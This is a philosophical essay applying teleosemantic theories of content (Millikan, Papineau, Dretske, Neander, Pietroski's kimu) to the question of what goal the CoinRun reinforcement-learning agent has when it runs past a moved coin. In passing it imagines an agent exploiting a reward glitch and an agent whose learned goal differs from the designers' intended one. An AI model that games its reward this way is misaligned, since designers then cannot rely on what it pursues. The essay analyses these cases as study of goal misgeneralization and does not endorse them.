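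A directive can fail most of the time. Millikan points out that most of our desires may never come true, and that some, such as the desire to square the circle, cannot. She holds that desires still have the function of bringing about their own fulfilment, because the mechanisms that form and use them survived thanks to the cases in which people wanted something beneficial and got it.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, reaches a similar result from a different starting point. On his account, if a system whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures B leads to E. When a vervet monkey hears the alarm call for an eagle, it looks up, which helps only if there is an eagle, so the call represents an eagle. The call would still represent an eagle even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls.

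In Papineau's account, a desire uses other states. Thirst uses information about where water is, and its particular purpose is to get water into the body. The content of the information depends on this purpose, so a state that guides what a thirsty animal drinks represents water.

This makes it easier to attribute goals to networks. Weights are poor candidates for desires if, as Millikan holds, a desire is a state that some other mechanism uses, because nothing later in the network uses a weight as a signal. But if a desire is a user, the weights that turn the screen image into movement could qualify, and their goal would be the end that training selected them to achieve. They would still differ from thirst, which comes and goes and competes with other desires, because the CoinRun weights work the same way on every frame.

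### Describing and directing at once

When a hen finds food, she calls her chicks. In Millikan's analysis, the call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it directs them to come and eat. The call performs this function only if there is food where the hen is, so it also describes food as being there. Millikan calls such signals *pushmi-pullyu representations*, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

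A pushmi-pullyu representation is a single state that both describes the world and directs behaviour, rather than a belief and a desire joined together. Millikan assumes that a hen's food call leads directly to the chick's behaviour, which varies with where the food is. On this assumption, the chick does not first form a belief that there is food by the hen, then call up a desire to eat, and then work out what to do. Pure descriptions and pure directives require more machinery, because an animal has to combine information about the world with a goal before it can use either.

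A *reactive* policy, which chooses each action from the current observation alone, resembles the chicks. Suppose a pattern of activations occurs when a pit is just ahead, and it makes jumping more likely. During training, jumping at that moment helped the character get across. If the theory applies, the pattern both describes a pit ahead and directs a jump. No other part of the network has to supply a desire to cross pits.

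It does not matter that the policy outputs probabilities and may not jump. Millikan thinks perception often works this way too. An animal's percept of a gap it could squeeze through describes the gap and directs the animal through it, but the directive part performs its function only when the animal goes through.

Artiga argues that adding this idea to Millikan's theory makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu. The definitions alone make the worry plausible. A state needs a user to represent anything, and the user must have the function of producing some effect. If the state is supposed to help bring about that effect, it counts as a directive. Even my belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet would be a directive, since its function is to guide me in fetching the umbrella. Millikan could answer that a belief has no particular effect to produce, since the same belief serves many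 different desires. But this answer requires a way to distinguish states with many uses from states with one.

In *Is Representation Rife?*, Papineau is more cautious about simple systems. He says that the teleosemantic analysis of beliefs and desires relies on specific features of a psychology that has both, and that without those features it is debatable whether to speak of representation at all. This suggests caution about the CoinRun agent's directive states, which may have the function of bringing something about but do not amount to a desire that the agent could weigh against another.

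### The verdict on CoinRun

Millikan developed her theory for organisms and their languages, so any conclusion about a policy network has to be inferred from it. The most useful passage is her 1990 discussion of learning, where she considers what would follow if all animals learned by the same general kind of conditioning. Explaining how such learning had helped animals would involve explaining how it homed in on reliable causes of reinforcement. Applied to one animal, this explanation would identify which causes of reinforcement the animal was homing in on, and therefore the goals of its learned behaviour.

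In CoinRun, touching the coin caused reinforcement, so the agent's goal is to reach the coin, even while it runs past one. In Papineau's terms, R is a pattern of activations near the middle of a level, B is moving right, and E is touching the coin. C, the condition that ensured moving right led to the coin, is that the coin lay to the right. The pattern therefore describes the coin as lying to the right and directs the agent to reach it.

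When the agent ran past a moved coin, the description was false and the directive unfulfilled, much as when a hoverfly darts after a bird. Paul Pietroski uses an imaginary animal, the kimu, to object that a creature cannot represent something it cannot detect. His objection would apply here if the network never learned to recognise coins.

The moved coins that the agent did collect have to count partly as luck. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off toward a stream, unaware that it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey's thirst has achieved its end, but its belief about the stream has not performed its function. Similarly, most of the moved coins that the agent got in the replication by Armstrong and colleagues just happened to be on its path. By Papineau's reasoning, the agent achieved its goal in those levels, but the states that sent it to the right did not perform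 their function.

The theory easily rules out the wall as the goal because the wall, like the redness of the coat, was not needed. If the wall had been missing in training and the coin had been in the same place, touching the coin would still have earned the reward, whereas reaching the wall would have earned nothing if the coin had been missing.

Going right is a more serious rival, because it was a real cause of the reward. The agent reached the coin by going right, so the training algorithm strengthened its tendency to go right. On Millikan's account, the hoverfly has two purposes, following the formula and catching females, and the first is a means to the second. Likewise, the CoinRun agent can have the purpose of going right as a means to reaching the coin.

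Millikan's example of a rat shows how a means can fail to serve its end. Rats that fall ill within a few hours of eating something afterwards avoid anything that tastes the same. A rat that eats soap and then falls ill from an unrelated infection acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, even if soap is harmless to rats. The rat has this purpose only because its learning mechanism has the function of keeping it away from poison, but avoiding soap doesn't serve that function.

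The CoinRun agent is in a similar position after the coin has moved. It achieves its purpose of going right and fails in its purpose of reaching the coin. The main difference is that going right had worked in training, whereas avoiding soap never saved the rat from anything. If we define the goal as whatever going right was a means to, the goal is the coin. This answer determines what counts as success for the agent, but it is a poor guide to what the agent will do next. It is better to predict its movements by assuming that it is trying to go right.

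### When the reward function is wrong

The verdict agrees with the designers' intention in CoinRun only because they rewarded what they wanted. Suppose that, through a coding error, the game had given the reward of 10 whenever the character reached the last square before the right-hand wall, whether or not a coin was there. Suppose also that the coin was always in that square during training, and that the level ended when the character got there.

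Every reward would then arrive at the same moment as in a version without the error. If the programmers started both training runs from the same random numbers, the runs would produce identical weights. But according to the theory, the two agents have different goals. The character's position explained reinforcement in the faulty version, so that agent's goal is to reach the end of the level. When someone moves the coin and both agents run past it, the agent from the correct version has failed and the agent from the faulty version has succeeded.

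The designers intend the same goal in both cases, but their intention doesn't affect what content the theory assigns. That content is the *rewarded condition*, which matches the intended goal only when the reward function is right.

Like Butlin's conclusion that a copied network has no goal, this result follows from making functions depend on history. It is awkward in practice because designers can inspect every weight and still not find the goal. They would have to look at the reward function and at what happened during training. Even then, knowing the agent's goal, as the theory defines it, will not tell them whether the agent will behave well in a new environment.

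### From the coin to the reward signal

The coin took priority over going right because going right was a means to reaching it. But touching the coin was itself a means to triggering the reward signal, which led the training algorithm to strengthen the agent's dispositions. By the same reasoning, it seems, the goal should be the reward signal. The same problem arises for the frog. Catching food mattered to its ancestors only because food kept them alive to have offspring, so perhaps the frog's visual state is about offspring.

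For policy-gradient methods, the chain should stop at the reward signal, which explains why the agent's dispositions persisted. Some would extend it to a lower *loss*, a number that a training algorithm is designed to reduce. But the loss in these methods is a formula whose slope gives the change in each weight, and its value need not fall as the agent improves, so a lower loss does not explain why the dispositions persisted.

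Papineau replies to the regress by arguing that parts of a system have *specific* functions, an idea he takes from Neander. The heart helps to circulate oxygen and so keeps the animal alive, but its specific function is to pump blood. If the heart pumps and no oxygen arrives, the fault may be in the lungs. Similarly, a desire for water has fulfilled its specific function once the water is in the body, even if the stomach then fails to absorb it. Millikan makes a similar restriction when she says that the "most proximate" Normal explanation of the hoverfly's turning mechanism mentions catching females but need not mention the resulting offspring.

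In CoinRun, the consumer-based view favours the coin over the reward signal as what the agent's goal is about. If the character touched the coin but a bug stopped the game from sending the reward of 10, we would look for the fault in the code that calculates rewards, because the policy would have done everything it was supposed to do.

But the same test can also push the content back in the other direction. If I stay thirsty because someone has tied my arms, my desire for water is not to blame, so perhaps its specific function is only to send the right commands to my arms. Similarly, a policy network's specific function might be only to output "right" when the character is in the middle of a level. Papineau defines a component's specific function as its most immediate effect at the level of analysis where we treat it as a single unit, so the test's result depends on what we treat as a unit.

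If the unit is the network, its most immediate effect is an action. But the question about CoinRun concerns the agent's goal, and it is natural to count the character that the network controls as part of the agent, just as my arms are part of me. The training algorithm and its reward signal are not part of the agent, since the agent keeps playing after the designers switch them off. If we define the agent this way, the last thing it brought about before the training algorithm took over was contact with the coin. This seems to me the best reason for stopping at the coin, though we have to decide where the agent ends, because the theory does not specify this.

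It also matters that the coin was the only source of reward. Artiga reports that Millikan defines a Normal explanation as the one that accounts for most past successes. Suppose a glitch also gave the reward of 10 whenever the character jumped in a certain corner, and the agent learned to exploit it. If the glitch accounted for 1% of the rewards, coins would still be the main explanation of the successes. If it accounted for half, no single event in the game would explain most of the successes, and the reward signal would be the obvious thing they had in common. The theory therefore gives more support to treating the reward signal as the goal when an agent has had many unrelated ways of obtaining it.

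The critic is an exception. Since its job is to estimate reward, a state that it uses can represent reward without any regress.

### The infected fly

Millikan's theory may also make contents too specific. The philosopher Richard Hall argued this with the example of an infected fly. A fly that carried a deadly infection would not have helped the frog's ancestors, so the flies that explain their success were uninfected. These flies were also free of poison, and no snake struck while the ancestors ate them. If the content includes everything the successes required, the frog's state represents something like *uninfected, non-poisonous food with no snake nearby*. A frog that caught a perfectly good fly just as a snake struck would then have misrepresented the fly.

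Millikan's principle about the coat is not enough to answer this, because the coat would be just as warm in another colour, but the frog would have been worse off with an infected fly. The restriction to the least detailed explanation helps more. We can explain how swallowing things fed the frog's ancestors by saying that the things were nourishing, without listing all the accidents that did not happen. We could also say that an infected fly isn't really food for a frog. The frog would then be misrepresenting the fly, which is not an absurd result.

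Another reply uses Millikan's 1995 definition, on which a descriptive state *adapts* its user to the condition it represents. The frog's visual state adapts the timing and direction of the snap to the presence of food. It doesn't adapt the snap to the health of the frog's stomach or the strength of gravity, which stay the same whether or not the state occurs. The definition therefore excludes constant background conditions from the content. It less clearly excludes the absence of infection, since one could equally say that the state adapts the snap to the presence of *uninfected* food. The boundary between what a state represents and what its user merely relied on therefore remains somewhat vague.

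In CoinRun, the objection could undermine the verdict itself. In every training success, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. If the goal were *to reach a coin at the right-hand end*, a coin in the middle would not be what the agent was after, and running past it would not be a failure.

The coin's position belongs in the descriptive content but not the directive content. It mattered to the agent's method, because going right led to coins only if they were on the right, so the descriptive content is that the coin lies to the right. But contact with a coin anywhere in the level would have earned the reward of 10, so "at the right-hand end" adds nothing to the explanation of why contact was worth achieving. Other conditions, such as the 1,000-step time limit, are more like the infection. The agent had to reach the coin before time ran out, and the theory leaves it unclear whether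 its goal was to reach the coin or to reach it within 1,000 steps.

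## The informational view: content is what the producer was selected to detect

Infected flies are a problem for Millikan because, on her theory, the content of the frog's state depends on everything the frog needed in order to benefit from its snap. In informational teleosemantics, content depends instead on what selection shaped the frog's visual system to detect. An infection makes no difference to how that system responds to a fly, so the frog's state cannot be about *uninfected* flies. Fred Dretske and Karen Neander both developed theories of this kind, but they disagree about what counts as detecting something, and only Dretske's theory covers desires.

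### How a state gains control of a movement

Dretske starts with *indication*. A state R indicates a condition C if, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of a doorbell. If the bell rings only when a person presses it, its ringing indicates that someone is at the door. If people made doorbells out of nuts and squirrels began to press them, the ringing would no longer indicate this. C does not have to cause R, since the two may have a common cause, but their occurring together cannot be a mere coincidence.

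A state cannot indicate something false, because R indicates C only if C is the case. Dretske therefore says that a state represents C if it has the *function* of indicating C, which it can fail to perform. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he describes how learning gives a state such a function. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate this with a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. From the start, some state of the rat's brain indicates that the light is on, but this state has no influence on the paw. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. After enough successes, the state makes the rat press the lever.

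The state gained control of the paw because it indicated the light. Dretske calls this *recruitment*, and it gives the state the function of indicating the light. If the state later occurs in the dark, it misrepresents.

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes the *triggering cause* of an effect, which comes just before it, from the *structuring cause*, which is why the trigger has that effect. The light coming on triggers the press, and the structuring cause is the history that connected the light to the paw.

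Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, objects that people who ask why someone acted are not asking about that person's distant past. If we learned that a man had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain what he did by his reasons. This objection matters less for trained agents. Researchers who ask why an agent ran past a coin usually want to know about its training, because that is what they can change.

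### Wall, coin or both

Dretske might have refused to apply his theory to a policy network. Butlin notes that Dretske once denied that genuine artificial intelligence was possible, because he thought intelligence has to come from learning and that being artificial rules this out. But a policy network's weights come from learning, so this reason does not exclude policy networks.

Suppose one pattern of activations in the CoinRun agent occurs whenever the end wall is just ahead, and that training connected this pattern to moving right. During training, the pattern indicated the wall. It also indicated the coin, even if the coin's pixels had no influence on it, because the level generator always put the two together.

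What the pattern represents depends on which of these facts explains its recruitment. The rat's state is about the light because the food depended on the light. In CoinRun the reward depended on the coin, and a pattern that indicated the wall but not the coin would not have led to reward. This favours the coin as the content. Dretske's theory would then agree with Millikan's that the agent misrepresented where the moved coin was. But the pattern indicated the coin only by indicating the wall, so the wall also helps to explain its recruitment, and the phrase "because it indicated" fits both explanations.

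A small change to the training levels makes the difficulty worse. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of levels, the probability of a coin ahead, given the pattern, falls to about 0.98. The pattern then no longer indicates the coin in the strict sense, although it still indicates the wall. Even one misplaced coin in 100,000 levels would have this effect. It would be strange if one level could change what the state was about while hardly changing the network.

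Dretske could treat the odd level as a failure of the background conditions, but he would need a reason beyond getting the desired answer to count "the coin is at the end" as a background condition. He also sometimes writes of the "maximally indicated state", which suggests a looser notion in which a state's content is whatever is most probable given that state. Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, endorses Neander's reply that this makes contents too vague. When a cell in a toad's brain fires, prey is always at least as likely to be somewhere in front of the toad as at one exact spot, yet toads can tell such spots apart. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, though he thinks some of its failures point toward a better theory.

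### A desire for whatever reinforces

The rat's state that indicates the light explains why it presses the lever when the light is on, but not why it wants food. According to Ludwig, Dretske identifies a *pure desire* for something with the tendency to link inner states to movements when those movements result in it. The rat has a pure desire for food because, when pressing the lever brings food, its brain links the state that indicated the light to the pressing. The desire's content is whatever reinforces the movement, in this case food.

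What this implies for the CoinRun agent depends on what we count as the agent:

- The policy network by itself has no pure desire. It never received the reward, and it does not change its own weights.
- The network together with the training algorithm does have a tendency to build links, and what sets this off is a high number. If someone changed the game so that the wall gave the reward of 10, the same algorithm would build links that led to walls. The desire is therefore for the reward signal.
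- If we also include the reward function, the piece of code that turns contact with the coin into a 10, the whole system builds links when the character touches the coin. The desire is then for the rewarded condition.

The last option is the closest parallel to the rat. A rat has its own means of registering food and changing its synapses, while the reward function does the registering for the CoinRun agent. But Ludwig argues that the tendency to build links is sensitive only to *proximal* stimuli, those that reach the learner directly. If he is right, the rat's pure desire is for a taste rather than for food, and the corresponding content in CoinRun is again the reward signal.

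Researchers usually freeze an agent's weights before they test it. On Dretske's theory, a pure desire is a tendency to change in response to reinforcement, which a frozen agent lacks. Taken literally, the theory implies that the agent that ran past the moved coin had no desire. Its states still represented things, because their contents depend on how they were recruited in the past. On Butlin's account, by contrast, the frozen agent keeps its goal.

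This seems too strict. A hungry, fully trained rat given a drug that stopped it from learning anything new, but otherwise left it unchanged, would still press the lever when the light came on and eat the food. It would be odd to say that it had stopped wanting food. One could amend the theory so that a system keeps a desire for whatever reinforced its behaviour in the past. The frozen agent would then desire the coin or the reward signal, depending on which we count as the reinforcer. This version is more plausible, but it is not the one Ludwig attributes to Dretske.

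It is also unclear whether reinforcement has much to do with desire. A review of the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out his reasoning. If being rewarded means getting something one desires, and reinforcement learning theory explains what reward is, then it also explains what desire is. The reviewer doubts that "reward" means the same thing in both premises. In ordinary use, a reward is something one deserves or works for. The 10 in CoinRun is a reward only in the technical sense that the algorithm strengthens whatever preceded it.

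Even if the technical sense is enough, Dretske's account deals with one link at a time. *Content, intention, and explanation* argues that the account has trouble with long sequences of behaviour whose parts make sense only together, as contributions to reaching a goal. A run through a CoinRun level looks like such a sequence. The agent jumps a pit, waits for a monster and climbs a ledge, and all of this brings it closer to the end. In training, a single source of reinforcement, the coin's reward, strengthened each of these links. But that source was outside the network, and it would not help to explain what unites the sequence in an agent with frozen weights and no desire.

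Ludwig's objection about the *plasticity* of behaviour, that the same belief can lead to very different actions, is less serious for such an agent. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back or plot your downfall, depending on what else I believe and want. A state recruited to cause one movement is a poor model of this belief. Lockery and Stich similarly conclude that Dretske's notion of representation suits animal learning better than human thought. A policy network is closer to the rat, because it does not combine a pattern with a changing set of desires, although the pattern's effect may depend on other patterns. For example, a wall ahead may make the agent run when the path is clear and jump when a monster is in the way.

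### Can being caused by something be a function?

Dretske and Neander both tie a state's content to its causes. Millikan and Papineau object that functions are selected *effects*, so a state's functions concern what it does, not what caused it.

Neander replies that some functions include a cause. A *response function* is the function of being caused by one thing to do another. Martinez's review of her book, also titled *A Mark of the Mental*, gives the example of melatonin, which makes animals sleepy. Many animals do better if they produce melatonin when the light dims than when it brightens, or at random. Selection can therefore favour animals for releasing melatonin in response to dimming light, and not just for releasing it. The response is still an effect of the gland, but a description of what selection favoured has to mention the dimming light that causes it.

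Another solution, which Shea has suggested, is to accept that functions concern only effects and add a separate requirement that the state carry information. A theory of content can use functions without relying on them alone.

Millikan has a further objection that applies more to Dretske than to Neander. She says her visual system cannot have the function of making sure that states of a certain type correlate with red things in general, because it has no control over what happens in anyone else's visual system. The CoinRun network has even less control over its correlations. The pattern near the wall indicated the coin only because the level generator put coins next to walls, and nothing in the network helped to keep them there. The network did, however, respond to the wall each time.

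Martinez points out that Millikan's theory already included response functions under another name. In 1984 she described *relational* functions, which are functions to produce something that bears a certain relation to something else. Her example was the mechanism that matches a chameleon's skin to its background. The disagreement is therefore about whether these functions determine content. Martinez also argues that Neander wrongly infers the function of a state from the function of its producer. A gland may have the function of releasing melatonin at night, but it does not follow that melatonin has the function of carrying information about the time of day, since its function may just be to cause sleepiness. Similarly, the early layers of a network might have the function of producing a pattern when a wall appears, while the pattern's function was only to move the character.

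Neander answers that saying a state has the function of carrying information about C just means that its producer has the function of producing it in response to C. This definition is consistent, but it is no longer obvious why a producer's function should determine what the state is about. She needs a separate argument for that, which she bases on what toads can see.

### What a toad can respond to

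Neander's *A Mark of the Mental* (2017) offers a theory of *sensory-perceptual* representations, such as a visual state that tracks the orientation of an edge. Her basic condition, as Martinez quotes it, is that a sensory-perceptual state R has the content *there's C* if and only if the system that produces it has the function of producing R-type events in response to C-type events, in virtue of their being C. A supplementary rule, meant to favour objects over the light they reflect, applies only after this condition.

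The words "in virtue of their being C" exclude features that merely accompany what the system responds to. In the frog, they exclude food:

1. The content of the frog's visual state is what selection shaped its visual system to respond to.
2. Selection can favour only dispositions that some ancestors had.
3. No ancestor's visual system responded to nutritional value as such. Whatever looked right set it off, nourishing or not.
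4. Selection therefore cannot have shaped the system to respond to nutritional value, so the state is not about food.

For Neander, the content is the combination of visible features that made a difference, roughly *something small, dark and moving*. Nutrition explains why responding to these features helped the frog's ancestors, but she does not count it as part of the content.

To support this reading, Neander examined how toads, whose prey-catching is very similar, recognise prey. As Egan describes it, a toad turns toward long, thin shapes that move lengthwise, as a worm does. The cells most closely associated with this response, called T5-2, are in the optic tectum, part of the midbrain. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) traces their input to cells in the retina, whose signals excite the T5-2 cells along one route and inhibit them along another. The balance between the two makes the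 T5-2 cells sensitive to worm-like shapes. They also respond to a red earthworm that is distasteful to toads, though fairly harmless. The content *worm-like thing moving there* helps to explain how this circuit works, whereas *prey* does not fit what the cells respond to.

On this view, the frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made no perceptual mistake, but such mistakes are still possible. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, may try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own leg, and on Neander's theory these are misrepresentations.

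Egan agrees that the case for visible features is decisive, but she argues that it doesn't depend on selection. To explain how a toad recognises prey, we need to know what its cells respond to now and how they affect other cells, whatever their history. In her view, such explanations get their standard of correctness from the mathematical function the system computes. An adding machine that gives 99 for 57 + 43 has made a mistake even if nobody knows where the machine came from.

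This objection is serious for trained networks, since researchers can change the input and measure each unit's response without knowing anything about training. But training history matters when a unit responds to more than one thing. Suppose a unit fires at the end wall and also, in a new level, at a tall crate of the same colour. Neander can say that the unit misrepresents the crate as a wall, because training shaped it on walls. To get the same result, Egan has to choose a mathematical function that the unit is supposed to compute, and she cannot tell from the measurements alone whether that function should exclude crates.

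### The end of the level

Neander's argument from sensitivity has a close parallel in the two-weight corridor network. Suppose we remove c, the side of the coin, from the network's input, so that its score is 3·a·w, where w is the side of the wall. The agent can still learn to go to the coin nearly every time in training, because the wall is always on the same side as the coin. But the derivative in the policy-gradient rule now depends only on w, so no update can make the network respond to the coin, however much reward the coin causes.

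By Neander's argument, the score in this network is about the wall. The coin explains why going toward the wall was rewarded, just as nutrition explains why snapping at small, dark things was useful.

However, her premise that selection can only favour existing dispositions needs a slight change here, because the policy-gradient rule raised both weights of the original network from zero. Gradient descent can create a sensitivity that the network lacked, as long as a small change in the weights would produce it, but it cannot make the network sensitive to something that leaves no trace in the input.

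When c is present, training shapes the network to respond to both the wall and the coin, though much more strongly to the wall. Neander's condition seems to give the score both contents, since it does not depend on the sizes of the weights. If the wall and the coin are on opposite sides, the score favours the wall, so it is accurate about the wall and mistaken about the coin.

The coin was visible in CoinRun's images, so the network could have learned to respond to it. If the state that steered the agent responded to the end wall instead, then by Neander's condition it represented the end of the level. It would have been accurate even when the agent ran past the moved coin, because the end of the level was still where the state represented it to be. On the consumer-based view, by contrast, the same state falsely represented the coin as lying to the right. Other states in the network may have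 responded to coins and represented them, but with little influence on where the agent went.

Martinez doubts that "in virtue of" is precise enough to exclude the rival content in the toad's case, since causal claims depend on context. One can properly say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look, and the scientists who first studied the frog's cells described a system for detecting bugs. This reasoning does not carry over to CoinRun. A bug causes the toad's cells to fire through its appearance, but if the agent's state responds only to the wall, the coin is merely next to the cause of that state.

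The content can include the coin again if we replace causation with correlation, as Collier proposes. On his theory, a state represents C if it has the function of *covarying* with C, that is, of occurring when C is present. The toad's cells have the function of covarying with both worm-like shapes and prey, so their firing represents both. Collier regards this as an advantage because *worm-like* explains how the toad processes what it sees, while *prey* explains why it makes sense for the toad to snap.

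By the same reasoning, the agent's state would represent both the end of the level and the coin. The wall would explain how the network turned pixels into movement, and the coin would explain why moving right was appropriate in training. The content in CoinRun therefore depends on which version of the informational view we apply. On a causal version, it is *the end of the level*. On a correlational version like Collier's, it is both *the end of the level* and *the coin*. Dretske's own version also relies on correlation, but it requires the correlation to be perfect, which makes it much less certain that the coin is part of the content.

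### From detecting to aiming

None of these contents is a goal. Martinez reports that Neander leaves the contents of thoughts, beliefs and desires out of her theory, so we can't use it alone to determine what an agent is trying to achieve. The CoinRun agent dodges monsters, so it presumably detects them, but it isn't aiming for them.

The simplest addition is that an agent aims for whatever it detects and approaches. If its steering state is about the end wall, the agent's goal would then be to reach the wall. This fits the ordinary test runs, but when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent kept going after passing through it. Perhaps no state represented a destination. The network may have detected pits, ledges and monsters, and its weights may have sent it right whenever none of them was in the way.

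Behaviour by itself is also a poor guide to aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The belief may make him nervous enough to serve that way, even though he doesn't want to double-fault. Similarly, the CoinRun agent generally missed the moved coins, but missing them was not its goal.

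The informational view could also use the second half of a response function. If the function is to be caused by C to do something, C could supply the descriptive content and the thing done could supply the directive content. This would extend the view naturally to motor states, which some informational theorists already include alongside perceptual ones. But a policy network makes an action such as "right" more probable, so this approach would give us an instruction for the next moment rather than a goal for the whole level.

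To show that the goal is about the coin, we have to trace the action's effects to the one that explains why training strengthened the action. This is Millikan's method for directives, and Neander has no reason to reject it, because she too holds that functions are selected effects. Someone could therefore combine her account of perception with Millikan's account of goals. On this combined account, the agent would accurately represent the end of the level, and its goal would be to touch the coin.

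This gives a third explanation of why the agent ran past the coin. The agent had the goal its designers intended and made no mistake about where anything was, but it had no state that connected the wall to the coin. That connection held in the training levels, and the agent could rely on it without representing it. When the researchers moved the coin, the connection no longer held, but no state in the agent became false.

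Dretske's account of desire is the other obvious source of a goal. When amended to count the reward function as part of the agent, it also makes the coin the goal. With either source, an informational theorist gets the goal from the consequences of the agent's actions, and the theory of detection explains only what the agent takes its surroundings to be.

### Things that training never contained

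A response function depends on what a system responded to in the past. Yet people and other animals seem able to perceive properties that no perceptual system had encountered before, such as a new shade of colour. If nothing in the past gave the system the function of responding to that shade, Neander's basic condition assigns no content to the state the shade produces.

The moved coin raises the same problem. In training, touching the coin ended the level, so the agent could hardly ever be to the right of a coin. Once the agent has run past a moved coin, the coin is on its left. Even if some unit responds to a coin on the left, training did not shape it to do so.

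Neander's solution uses similarities within a family of states. A system may have the function of producing inner *analogs* of things outside it, so that more similar states represent more similar things. A new state gets its content from its place in the family. If one state represents a darker blue and another a lighter blue, a state halfway between them represents an intermediate blue, even if that state has never occurred before.

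Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, argue that this leaves the new contents indeterminate. They imagine a system with five states for different accelerations. Given its history, the first stands for no acceleration, the second for up to 1 metre per second squared, and the fifth for more than 5. The third and fourth states have never occurred. Their place in the series suggests that they stand for accelerations between 1 and 5, but the boundary between them is unclear because Neander allows an analog system to stretch or compress the distances between the things it represents. The coin to the left is a harder case because it lies outside the range that training covered, rather than in a gap within it.

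A different solution is to assign functions to dispositions instead of particular past responses. If a disposition made a difference to success, we could count every manifestation of it as performing a function, even in new conditions. This fits neural networks well, because those that process images commonly apply the same small detector, with the same weights, at every position on the screen. If a detector's response to coins on the right contributed to reward, its response to a coin on the left would manifest the same disposition, and the state would represent a coin at that position.

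But the unit that fired at both the wall and the tall crate used the same weights for both. If its response to the crate is another manifestation of a successful disposition, the state represents the crate correctly. To count this response as an error, we have to say that responding to walls and responding to crates are different dispositions, although the network computes both responses in the same way.

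## Whether a goal can be something the network does not detect

Suppose the state that steered the CoinRun agent responded to the end wall and was unaffected by coins. On the consumer-based view, the state can still be about the coin, because contact with the coin explains why training kept the behaviour. On Neander's view it can't, because training cannot have shaped the network to respond to coins if the network never responded to them. In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented an animal, the kimu, to show how implausible it is for a state to be about something its owner never detects.

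### Kimu, snorf and a red flag

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes imaginary creatures called kimu, which are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red. These kimu enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some flowers. This happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Natural selection favours the mutation solely because its carriers avoid the snorf.

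Pietroski wants to say that B means *red* and that kimu like looking at red things. On Millikan's theory, climbing helped the kimu because there were no snorf on the hill, so B means that a place is free of snorf, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. As a behavioural test, Pietroski proposes planting a red flag in a crowd of snorf, which the kimu will then eagerly join. A living kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one, so it seems wrong to say it thinks about them.

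The story matches CoinRun closely:

| | Kimu | CoinRun agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the inner state responds to | red | the end wall (by assumption) |
| What made the response worthwhile | the absence of snorf | the coin |
| Why the two went together | red things were on hilltops and snorf in the valley | the level generator put the coin next to the wall |
| What the state leads to | climbing | moving right |
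| What kept the mechanism | natural selection | the training algorithm |
| What separates the two | a red flag among the snorf | a coin moved away from the wall |

A kimu may be unable to recognise snorf at all, whereas the coin was visible on the CoinRun agent's screen, and agents trained with coins in varied places learned to fetch them. If the CoinRun agent could not detect coins, that was a result of its training. The corridor network that never receives the coin's side as an input is a closer counterpart to the kimu.

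A more important difference is that Pietroski stipulates that kimu *enjoy* red, so they like red before anyone has applied a theory of content. Much of the story's force comes from this stipulation. Nobody can stipulate that the CoinRun agent likes walls, and it kept going after it had passed through one.

Pietroski took such cases as grounds for rejecting all teleological theories, according to Rountree's reply to him, *The Plausibility of Teleological Content Ascriptions* (1997). But Neander's theory gives the answer Pietroski wants. The kimu's mechanism was not disposed to respond to the absence of snorfs, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. On her theory, that red places were usually safe is a background fact about evolution and not part of what B means. B would misrepresent if something green set it off.

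Millikan accepts that, on her theory, B is about snorf. She replies that a state need not be caused by the properties it represents. If it had to be, she argues, a tortoise could not think that there is chow in some direction, because nobody can see that a thing is nutritious.

Millikan's tortoise example is not enough to show that a goal can be something the network does not detect. Being nutritious is a property of the plant the tortoise sees, but the coin is a different object from the wall. Her honeybees are a better precedent, because they respond to a dance and fly to nectar they have not detected. But the bee that danced had found the nectar, whereas in CoinRun, if the assumption about the steering state is right, nothing that led to the state had detected the coin.

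### Features that always occur together

Jerry Fodor had a more general objection to teleosemantics. If doing M in the presence of F helps an animal, and F always occurs together with G, then doing M in the presence of G helps it just as much. If flies were the only small, dark, moving things in a frog's habitat, we could equally say that the frog's visual system has the function of detecting flies or of detecting small, dark, moving things. The content would then depend on how we chose to describe the function. In the original CoinRun levels, "go to the coin" and "go to the end" likewise earned the same reward.

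The usual reply relies on Elliott Sober's point that a trait is selected *for* a property only if the property helped to cause the selection, which is why the heart's thumping is not its function. Coins and walls always occurred together in training, but only contact with the coin triggered the reward.

Millikan's answer about the frog is similar. In "Teleosemantics and the Frogs" (2024), she complains that the large literature on the example has misrepresented how teleosemantics works. One mistake, she has argued, is to explain the frog's success statistically, by saying that most small, dark things near a frog are flies, so a frog that swallows one has probably swallowed a fly. But the theory is about what *caused* the success, and a high probability of swallowing a fly does not cause anything.

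Fodor later argued that content is finer-grained than any history of selection. Every triangle has three sides as well as three angles, and he assumes that laws of nature ensure that every creature with a heart has a kidney. We can think of one property in each pair without the other, but on his argument selection cannot favour a response to only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that if the two properties have different causal powers, they can play different roles in selection. If they don't, then on some views they are the same property, so there is nothing to distinguish.

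Under CoinRun's rules, a character collects the coin in exactly those levels that it ends alive and before time runs out. If the program checks for contact with the coin, then gives the reward of 10 and ends the level, contact causes the reward and the level's ending is a side effect, like the thump a heart makes as it pumps blood.

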